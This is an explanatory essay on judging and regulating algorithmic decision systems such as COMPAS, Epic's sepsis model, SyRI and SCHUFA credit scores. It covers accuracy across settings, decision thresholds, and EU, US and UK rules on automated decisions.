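| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy | Insurance and its price |

The gap between arrests and offending matters for COMPAS because police do not see every crime and may patrol some neighbourhoods more than others. A model that predicts arrests well can therefore still predict offending poorly. The bank's score has less of this problem, because a default is close to the outcome a lender wants to avoid.

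ImpactPro is the best-known failure. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that it underestimated how much Black patients would benefit from extra care. The model used low costs as a sign of good health, but less money had been spent on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill. The usual remedy is to have the model predict a better target. But *When is automated decision making legitimate?* raises the possibility that the health system only wanted to cut costs. In that case, the model predicted what the health system wanted it to, and the objection is to the goal itself. A regulator that checks only whether the target matches the goal would miss this problem.

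A target can also lose its meaning once people know about it. One proposal for allocating donated kidneys would have ranked patients by how many years of life a transplant was expected to add. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have ranked higher, which would have given people with kidney disease an incentive to take less care of their kidneys. This was one reason for rejecting the proposal.

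### Whether it beats present practice

Present practice is a better standard than perfection for judging a system, because the people now making the decisions also get many wrong. The comparison needs figures from the place where the system will run. Epic, an American health software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who develops the condition above a random patient who does not, so guessing scores 0.5. According to Wang and colleagues, an outside study in 2021 measured 0.63.

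Differences in base rates cause a similar problem. The Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool, was fitted to 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data. A threshold that made sense for the original cases leads courts in these places to detain too many people.

Another of the seven flaws arises when groups have different base rates. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of the people a tool labels high-risk reoffend, as do 20% of those it labels low-risk. The tool labels 50 of 100 people in group A high-risk and 25 of 100 in group B. In group A, 20 of the 60 people who would not reoffend are labelled high-risk, a false positive rate of 33%. In group B, 10 of 70 are, a rate of 14%. Each label corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups, yet people who would not reoffend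 are more than twice as likely to be labelled high-risk if they are in group A. This is a serious problem, but it is not a reason to prefer human judges, whose assessments would have the same problem if they were equally reliable for both groups.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked 400 people recruited online to read short descriptions of real defendants and predict who would reoffend within two years. Their predictions were 62% accurate on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A 2020 replication, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, obtained nearly the same result under the same conditions. But algorithms did better than people on three other datasets, and the gap was especially wide when participants did not learn after each case whether they had been right. Judges rarely get the prompt feedback that participants in the original experiment received, so that experiment probably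 overstated the accuracy of human judgment.

The strongest evidence for prediction comes from bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used several hundred thousand New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 and trained a model on defendants whom judges had released. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers partly overcame this problem because the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants.

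Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. Researchers have records of how the 90 behaved after release, so they can use the model to pick the ten riskiest for jail and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judges released. If fewer of the model's 80 got into trouble, the model chose better than the strict judges.

In a wider simulation, the model ranked all defendants by risk. Using this ranking, courts could have either cut crime by up to 24.7% at the same jailing rate or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the researchers found that courts could make these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

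Although these numbers are described as "crime", they mainly measure failure to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. The simulation inferred how jailed defendants would have behaved from similar defendants who were released. If a judge jailed someone for a reason missing from the records, such as a threat made in the courtroom, that defendant was more dangerous than the data suggest and the simulation overstates the gain. It also assumes that judges follow the ranking exactly, which they may not do in practice.

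Kleinberg and colleagues still weaken the general case against prediction. Their work suggests that judges make large and avoidable errors, so keeping an algorithm out also harms people. Wang and colleagues have a good reply about the choice of remedies, because Kleinberg's simulation compares ways of choosing whom to jail and leaves out reminders or the end of money bail. But in their own survey, the evidence was partial or circumstantial for about three-fifths of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, which they attribute largely to secretive developers and a lack of published research. This supports asking developers for proof, but it does not establish that all eight systems do more harm than the practices they replaced.

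For high-stakes decisions, there is a case for requiring a system to do more than slightly outperform people. Suppose a loan officer working alone gets 10% of cases wrong and the system gets 9% wrong. An attentive officer using the system might catch a third of its errors, bringing the rate down to 6%. But when a system is usually right, experts and novices alike tend to accept its output without checking, which is known as automation bias. The rate then stays at 9%, and after a few years the officer may have lost the skill to decide without the system. The most dangerous systems are therefore those that are accurate enough to gain people's trust but still make too many errors to run unchecked.

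Under the proposed condition, a high-stakes tool must be significantly better than people at the particular task, so that little is lost if people simply follow it. One exception is for plainly imperfect tools that give people information they could not gather themselves, such as a reoffending estimate from a large database. People are less likely to defer to a tool they know is unreliable, but this protection weakens as the tool improves.

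This condition also rules out systems that are only slightly better. Over 100,000 decisions, a system with an error rate one percentage point lower would prevent 1,000 errors. Banning it until it achieves a larger margin forgoes that benefit. Someone also has to decide what margin "significantly" requires. A sensible regulator might accept a small margin for loans of a few hundred euros and demand a large one for decisions about jail.

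### Whether someone can undo an error

Some wrong decisions are easier to reverse than others. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan can grant it a few days later, though by then the applicant may have lost the car they wanted to buy. But if a court wrongly jails a defendant for a month, no later ruling can restore that time, and the defendant may also lose a job and a home. The harm can be just as irreversible when a court wrongly releases someone who then kills.

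One of the two kinds of error is also easier to notice. A released defendant who commits a crime appears in the statistics, but a jailed defendant who would have committed none has no way to prove it, and neither does a refused borrower who would have repaid. A deployer that waits for complaints before correcting errors will therefore miss some of them.

To undo an error, the affected person must be able to find out about it, dispute the data and reach someone who can change the decision. Wang and colleagues found that none of the eight systems they studied adequately provided any of this. They also point out that explanations and appeals cost money, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive. As an example of what can go wrong, they cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of fraud. Some families faced debts of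 hundreds of thousands of euros, and the government resigned in 2021.

Wang and colleagues would demand more justification when the consequences are severe, when people cannot go to another decision-maker, and when the decision imposes a burden rather than offering an opportunity. A defendant, for example, cannot choose another court. A refused borrower can usually try another bank, though this helps less if every bank in town buys the same score.

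### Whether a less intrusive means would do

Even an accurate and correctable system may take more from people than its purpose requires. For college places or research grants, Wang and colleagues suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, so that nobody has to pretend to know who will do best. They would not use a lottery for bail, where equal treatment matters more. In other cases, basing decisions on a few published categories, such as age and income, may be enough.

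If 5% of benefit claims contain a serious error, 1,000 random checks will find about 50. A score whose flags are right 15% of the time will find the same number with about 333 checks, so inspectors visit about 667 fewer households. But the office must process every claimant's records to produce the scores, including those of the many claimants it will never visit. Which method is less intrusive depends on how much data the score uses and how unpleasant a check is.

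In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague weighed such interests in a case about SyRI (System Risk Indication). The Dutch government used SyRI to link data held by different public bodies and flag people for possible investigation of benefit, tax or labour-law fraud. The legislation allowed the use of seventeen categories of data, including work, tax, debts, housing and education. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued.

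The court applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and permits only interference that is necessary in a democratic society. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. It then asked whether the legislation struck a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion. Although a flag was not itself a penalty, the court held that it significantly affected a person's private life, partly because the authorities could keep it on file for up to two years.

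The legislation failed because its safeguards were inadequate. The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the people affected nor the court could check how SyRI reached its results. The authorities did not automatically tell people they had been flagged. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, which created a risk of bias against poor people and immigrants, and outsiders could not examine that risk. The court also found that the legislation did too little to prevent projects from linking more data than they needed. It declared the relevant legislation incompatible with Article 8, and the government did not appeal.

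The judgment did not forbid all fraud scores. A government could try again with less data and a model that outsiders can inspect. The state's main argument for secrecy was that fraudsters would adapt if they knew the indicators. This is a real concern, but the state could have partly addressed it by letting an independent body inspect the model in confidence. Without such a check, the state was asking the court to trust that the system was proportionate.

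### Who has to justify the use, and when

All five questions are easier to answer honestly before a deployer has paid for a system. Wang and colleagues offer 27 questions, two to five for each flaw, and would stop developers who cannot answer them satisfactorily. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) concludes that people generally oversee algorithms poorly, and therefore proposes a procedure for public agencies.

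An agency would first check whether its plan crosses a "red line", a use so unjust that even an accurate algorithm would not make it acceptable. Green's examples from the public debate include facial recognition and predictive policing. If the plan crosses no red line, the agency would consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the decision-making. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

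Green proposes testing the combination of person and algorithm before adoption, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. Amsterdam ran a trial of its welfare score and then dropped it. Under Green's proposal, the agency would next publish a written justification and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required something similar for surveillance technology since 2018: city departments must report on a proposed use, and the city council votes on it in public. This procedure is slow, and it places a burden on new algorithms that old human practices never faced. A city could keep a bad manual process because nobody had time to write the report needed to replace it.

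The AI Act contains a milder duty, the fundamental rights impact assessment. Under Article 27, public bodies and private firms that provide public services must assess most high-risk systems before first use. The same duty applies to deployers of credit scores or of risk and pricing systems for life and health insurance. The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, and the arrangements for human oversight and complaints. The duty starts in December 2027, along with the other Annex III duties.

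In a May 2026 note for the Commission's research department, the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero set out a method for such assessments. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the note is advice for researchers applying for EU money and "does not constitute official EU guidance". The assessor takes each right separately, weighs the probability and severity of harm, the number of people exposed and the effort needed to remedy the harm, and then gives that right a rating of low, medium, high or very high.

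The method deliberately gives no overall rating, because an average can hide a serious risk. Suppose the bank rates its score as medium for data protection, very high for equal treatment, and low for both health and education. If it counted these as 2, 4, 1 and 1, the average would be 2, or "medium", despite the danger of discrimination. The note also warns against relying on the data protection assessments many organisations already carry out, because these tend to treat every problem as one of data protection and give other rights little attention.

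A deployer has to send the results of its Article 27 assessment to the national authority, but it does not have to wait for approval. A bank that finds a very high risk to equal treatment can describe the safeguards it plans and start using the score the same day. If the authority disagrees, it has to intervene against a system already in use.

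## Stating the permitted purpose and what changes when the decision changes

An impact assessment needs to describe exactly how a deployer will use a system. If the description is vague, a system approved for one decision can end up being used for another, where its flags may be wrong far more often or may lead to an action that the evidence does not support.

### A vague purpose and a precise one

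Suppose a hospital buys software that warns staff about sepsis. The supplier's brochure gives its purpose as "helping clinical staff identify patients at risk and improve outcomes". The hospital could write its own statement:

> Every 15 minutes, the system estimates the probability that an adult on a general ward will meet the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis within 12 hours. When the estimate passes the sepsis committee's threshold, the ward nurse examines the patient within 30 minutes and decides whether to call a doctor. Staff may not use the estimate to withhold antibiotics, allocate intensive-care beds or compare wards. They also may not use it for children or for patients who have not yet had a blood count.

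Sepsis-3 is a standard clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and signs that organs are failing.

One way to test a purpose statement is to apply it to awkward requests. On a busy night, a manager wants to give the last intensive-care bed to the patient with the highest sepsis score. The brochure's wording allows this, since the manager is identifying patients at risk. The hospital's wording rightly forbids it, because a patient with heart failure may need the bed more and have a low sepsis score.

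The precise version also specifies what happens after a flag. The hospital needs this to decide how many false alarms are tolerable, because a false alarm that takes ten minutes of a nurse's time is much less serious than one that puts a patient on strong drugs. The hospital can also check whether the system achieves its purpose by counting how many flagged patients develop sepsis within 12 hours, whereas no result could show that the system had failed if its stated purpose were only to "help".

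A precisely stated purpose rules out some good uses along with the bad ones. If doctors in the emergency department want the alerts too, they have to ask the committee, which should test the system on their patients first. If that takes a year, they may start using the system without approval.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The hospital's statement binds its own staff, but the EU's AI Act classifies a system mainly by the purpose its provider has stated. Under Article 3(12), the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales materials all define that purpose, so a slide in a sales presentation can count. A deployer that changes the purpose can take on the provider's duties.

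Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The manager's use of sepsis scores to allocate beds is a plausible example. Such misuse does not by itself make a system high-risk, but the provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse and warn deployers about them.

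This distinction is harder to apply to a product with no particular purpose, such as a general chat assistant. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass" them. This holds especially where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

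If a company advertises an assistant with a video of a manager ranking job applicants, the assistant is high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines, even if a clause in its terms forbids use in recruitment. To avoid this classification, the company would have to drop the video and state the exclusion clearly in its manual, contracts, advertising and technical documentation. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes the result as a presumption against broadly marketed systems that may be hard for providers to rebut.

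Under the draft, a foreseeable high-risk use counts as misuse if the provider has excluded it everywhere, and as part of the intended purpose otherwise. That seems fair to buyers, who rely on what the provider tells them. But the passage on exclusions does not require the product to block the excluded use, so a provider can apparently still avoid the high-risk duties just by stating the exclusion everywhere.

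A system's purpose can also change its status. According to DLA Piper, the draft generally excludes systems that banks use to calculate the risk of their loan portfolios under capital rules. That exclusion no longer applies if a bank also uses the system to assess applicants. The draft also describes creditworthiness as the ability and willingness to pay for services or credit. That wording might cover a score for phone contracts, one of the cases that the act's list leaves unclear.

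The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but it does not appear to have been published by early December.

### How the FDA separates clinical software

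In the United States, the intended purpose helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical software as a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excluded some decision-support software from device regulation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria that such software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns and signals from sensors.
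2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis or a test result in the patient's record.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

One example that meets all four is a product that lists treatment options for a patient with end-stage kidney disease. It takes the diagnosis, test results and demographic details from the patient's record and compares them with published practice guidelines. The doctor can see which guidelines it used, how the patient matched them and whether any data were missing. The decision is not urgent, so the doctor has time to check.

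An alarm for sepsis or stroke remains a device, even if it draws on the same kind of patient record, because it gives a specific diagnostic output instead of options and supports a decision that staff must make quickly. The FDA reasons that people under time pressure are more prone to automation bias because they cannot properly consider other information.

Changing only the time frame of a prediction can change how FDA treats the software. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, FDA will regulate it. A doctor can check the basis for a long-range forecast before acting on it, and it might only prompt a talk about smoking, whereas a 24-hour forecast could send the patient to hospital that afternoon.

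The heart forecast falls under a policy that FDA introduced in January 2026. In its 2022 guidance, FDA had required software to offer a list of options, even when only one made medical sense. FDA still interprets the law this way, but it now declines to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. FDA also moved its objection to time-critical uses from the third criterion to the fourth, with little practical effect. The current text, dated 29 January, corrects a leftover reference to time-critical decisions in the 6 January version.

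Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA does not explain how a developer should judge that only one option is appropriate or when a decision becomes time-critical. The fourth criterion concerns what the software enables a doctor to do, so the kidney software could meet it even in a hospital that scheduled appointments so tightly that no doctor ever opened the guidelines behind a recommendation.

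### Why accuracy in one place does not carry to another

A system that is accurate in one setting can be less accurate in another. For example, a system might have a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of the people who have the condition, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it correctly does not flag 90% of those who don't. Here is what happens when it screens 1,000 people in two different populations.

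| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 16 |
| People without the condition | 800 | 980 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 160 of 240, or 67% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

The system has not become worse at telling people apart. There are simply fewer people to find and more people to flag by mistake. If b is the base rate, the general formula is

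share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

Odds make the same calculation easier. A flag is eight times as likely for someone with the condition (80%) as for someone without it (10%), so it multiplies the odds of having the condition by eight. At a base rate of 20%, the odds rise from 1:4 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. At a base rate of 2%, they rise only from 1:49 to 8:49, a probability of 14%.

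For a bank, this can make a profitable system useless. Suppose the condition is default and, as before, the bank loses €6,000 on a default and earns €1,000 on a repaid loan. The bank refuses everyone the system flags. In the population with a 20% base rate, it avoids €960,000 in losses and gives up €80,000 in interest, a gain of €880,000 per 1,000 applicants. In the other population, it avoids €96,000 in losses and gives up €98,000 in interest, so it would be €2,000 better off lending to everyone.

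A regulator that cleared the system after a trial in the first population would have learned little about its value in the second. The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both populations, but they often differ.

### Why the threshold has to move

The cost of errors also changes with the decision. Suppose someone has probability p of having the condition. Failing to act costs p × C(FN) on average, where C(FN) is the cost of a false negative. Acting costs (1 − p) × C(FP) on average, where C(FP) is the cost of a false positive. Acting is cheaper once p exceeds

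threshold = C(FP) / (C(FP) + C(FN))

For the bank, this gives 1,000 / (1,000 + 6,000), or about 14%, the same break-even point as before. Suppose the bank finds two more uses for the score. It could phone customers to offer free budgeting advice, or demand early repayment from existing borrowers. The costs below are invented, but their order is realistic.

| Action | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative | Threshold |
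|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a call with an adviser | €30 | €1,470 | 2% |
| Refuse a new loan | €1,000 | €6,000 | 14% |
| Demand early repayment | €9,000 | €6,000 | 60% |

A customer who scores 23% should get the call and be refused a new loan, but the bank should leave their existing loan alone. Staff who see only a red light that comes on at 14% cannot make these distinctions. Anyone who uses the light to decide whether to demand early repayment will call in loans from many people who would have repaid.

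The result also depends on whose gains and losses the organization counts. The development fund had a higher threshold because it included the benefit to the town, and a bank would too if it included the harm a wrong refusal does to the applicant.

The formula works only if about 14% of people who score 14% have the condition. This stops being true when the base rate changes. Suppose a provider fits a model where the base rate is 20%, and a deployer uses it where the rate is 2%. If people with the condition look the same in both places, and so do people without it, a score of 50% now means a probability of about 7.5%. To act at a true probability of 14%, the deployer would have to set the threshold at 67%. Courts have this problem when they apply a national pretrial tool in places where violent reoffending is rare.

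### COMPAS moves from corrections to sentencing

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), the American reoffending score, was designed to help prison and probation authorities. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections used it when deciding on treatment, supervision and parole, but the scores also appeared in the reports judges read before sentencing.

In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated Loomis high on all three of its risk scales. The report to the judge warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. The judge mentioned the high risk when explaining the sentence of six years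 in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that this use of COMPAS violated the right to due process, partly because the company that made it kept its method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges could use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report that contains the scores must also warn the judge that:

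- the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores rest on group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin's population;
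- its developers did not design it for sentencing.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

The last two warnings correspond to the two calculations above. Without a Wisconsin study, a judge could not know how often a "high" rating was right in that state. And a threshold suited to supervision can be far too low for prison. If missing a future offender is nine times as bad as imposing an unnecessary supervision meeting, the threshold for requiring the meeting is 1/10, or 10%. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Someone who applied that ratio to extra prison time would set the threshold at 10/11, or 91%. If 60% of people with a high rating reoffended, the rating would justify the meeting but not the extra prison time.

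The warnings contain no numbers, so a judge who learns that a tool was made for another purpose still has to guess how much to discount its results. The court also let judges use COMPAS to help assess whether an offender could live safely under supervision in the community, but not to decide whether to send that person to prison. This distinction is difficult to apply because the two questions are nearly the same for many defendants.

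The ruling can reasonably be defended. Judges already guess at future risk, often with less evidence, and a complete ban would not have stopped them from guessing. But the court could have required a local study before allowing further use of the scores, and it instead let judges keep using them while they waited for one.

### The Epic sepsis model

A system can also fail when it is used in the field it was built for. Epic built the first version of its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals then adopted the model.

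*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), an outside study, measured an AUC of only 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms.

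Epic disputed the study, and part of the disagreement was about what the model should predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong. But Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Both sides could be right because they were measuring different things, which is why the hospital's purpose statement names a definition of sepsis.

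University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or tests. The model's inputs included antibiotics, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. A model that responds to such orders might help a hospital count its sepsis cases, but it gives staff little early warning.

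Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

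Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as trained locally to predict Sepsis-3, so Epic had changed both the outcome it predicts and the population it is trained on. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it performed better than the first version on every measure at every site.

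To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Score threshold | Specificity | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

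If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The base rate of sepsis alone does not explain the differences between hospitals. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, yet a smaller share of Michigan's flags were right, because the model wrongly flagged 17% of patients without sepsis there and only 4% at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model detects infections from outside the hospital more easily than those that begin inside it. A hospital therefore cannot predict how well the system will perform from its base rate, and has to test the system on its own patients.

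The number of alerts staff would have to evaluate to find one true case also depends on the time frame. It is between four and eight over a whole hospital stay, but between 21 and 35 for sepsis within the next 12 hours. The lower workload may be acceptable for a watchlist, but the higher one would probably exhaust nurses who had to reach every flagged patient within 30 minutes, as the hospital's purpose statement requires.

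These results probably make the second version look better than it is. The researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count, which removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The alerts may also have prompted the antibiotic and test orders that the study used to identify sepsis, although overall sepsis rates did not change. The study did not examine whether the alerts saved lives.

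In a statement quoted by the health-technology reporter Vaidya, Epic said that the current model's local customisation addresses variation between sites, and that it already advises customers to validate such models locally. That does not help patients where the first version is still running. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using it, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version.

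## How much influence on a decision brings a system under the limit

Even if a hospital states the purpose of a sepsis alert precisely, the alert's influence on decisions can vary between wards. Nurses on one ward may go to every flagged patient, while nurses on another glance at the screen and carry on as before.

Laws on automated decisions have to specify how much a system must influence a decision before the rules apply. Under the GDPR, the UK's rules and California's, this depends on whether a person took a real part in the decision. In Colorado and New York City, it depends on how much weight the system's output carried. Coverage under the EU's AI Act depends mainly on the task a system is meant to perform. As a result, the same tool can be covered in Colorado but not in California.

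### Whether a person took part

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. Read literally, "solely" would allow an official to take a decision outside the article just by signing it.

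The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. The UK also relaxed the restrictions on these decisions, which are now generally lawful if the organisation provides safeguards. Stricter conditions remain for those that use sensitive data such as health records.

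"Meaningful" rules out a bare signature but does little to settle the case of the loan officer with four minutes per file. California's regulations, which apply from 1 January 2027, are more specific. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a significant decision "without human involvement". Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sets out the three things a person must do or have for their involvement to count:

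- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The loan officer probably passes the first part, because they have learned what "23%" means, and the third, because the bank lets officers override the score. The second part is more difficult, because four minutes might be enough to read a short application but not to look into a missed payment. A regulator would need to know how long officers kept each file open and what they read, and the bank may not have recorded either.

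### When another firm's score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores to banks and other businesses. A bank refused a loan to a person known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete entries that were allegedly wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

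If that argument had succeeded, OQ would have had no effective right to an explanation of the score. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of a solely automated decision. SCHUFA would not have owed this information, because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not have provided it, because a lender generally does not know how a score it buys works.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that producing a score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases", so the score played a determining role.

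The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. This closes the gap Bygrave found in the 1995 directive, which allowed states to give people only a right to object. A credit agency whose scores count as decisions must therefore qualify for one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant provision regulated the use of scores but not their production.

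The ruling makes token review less useful to a lender and its supplier. Even if a loan officer signs every refusal, a bought score is already a solely automated decision if the officer nearly always follows it. The reasoning applies less clearly when a bank builds its own score, because the bank then has the information the applicant wants. The gap that worried the judges is smaller in that case, and a court would probably go back to examining what the officer did.

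A credit agency also cannot tell from its own product whether the ruling applies. Suppose it sells the same score to two banks, and one refuses 97 of every 100 low scorers while the other refuses 55. The score probably counts as a decision at the first bank but may not at the second. The agency would have to find out how its customers use the score, and they may not want to tell it. The CJEU took the phrase "almost all" from the Wiesbaden court's findings and did not say where between 55 and 97 the line falls.

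### The Uber fine

The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber for breaking Article 22. The European Data Protection Board's October 2026 summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, describes how Uber's systems automatically deactivated a driver's account for a time if the company suspected fraud or the driver's customer reviews were too low. Persistently low reviews led to permanent deactivation. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were blocked.

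The case began when a human rights group submitted complaints from 171 French drivers to the French authority. Because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, the Dutch authority took over the case. The Dutch authority examined incidents between 2018 and 2022 and found that Uber had made fully automated decisions in breach of the GDPR and had told drivers too little about them. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine of €824,990,000. No court has given a final decision.

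According to the authority, this was an easy case for the narrow test because no person reviewed the suspicion before the driver's account was blocked. The fine gives other companies a strong reason to add a human reviewer, but an employee who confirmed 300 deactivations a day could take a company outside a literal reading of "solely" and leave the drivers no better off.

### Colorado's lower threshold

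Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. It would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. According to the American law firm Davis Polk, the state postponed the law from February to June 2026, and in April the US Department of Justice joined a lawsuit against it by the AI company xAI. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk-management programmes, and concentrates on telling people when a system has affected a decision about them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

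The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. The technology's output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision (one large enough to matter), and it must also affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial or clerical uses do not count.

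Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, written about the proposal behind the law, calls this threshold higher than the 2024 test, under which a system only had to assist a decision and be capable of altering it. CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, complains that the threshold is significantly lower than California's. Both are right, because Colorado's law excludes an output that could have changed a decision but did not, which the 2024 test would have covered. It still covers an output that tips a close decision by a careful official, which California's test does not.

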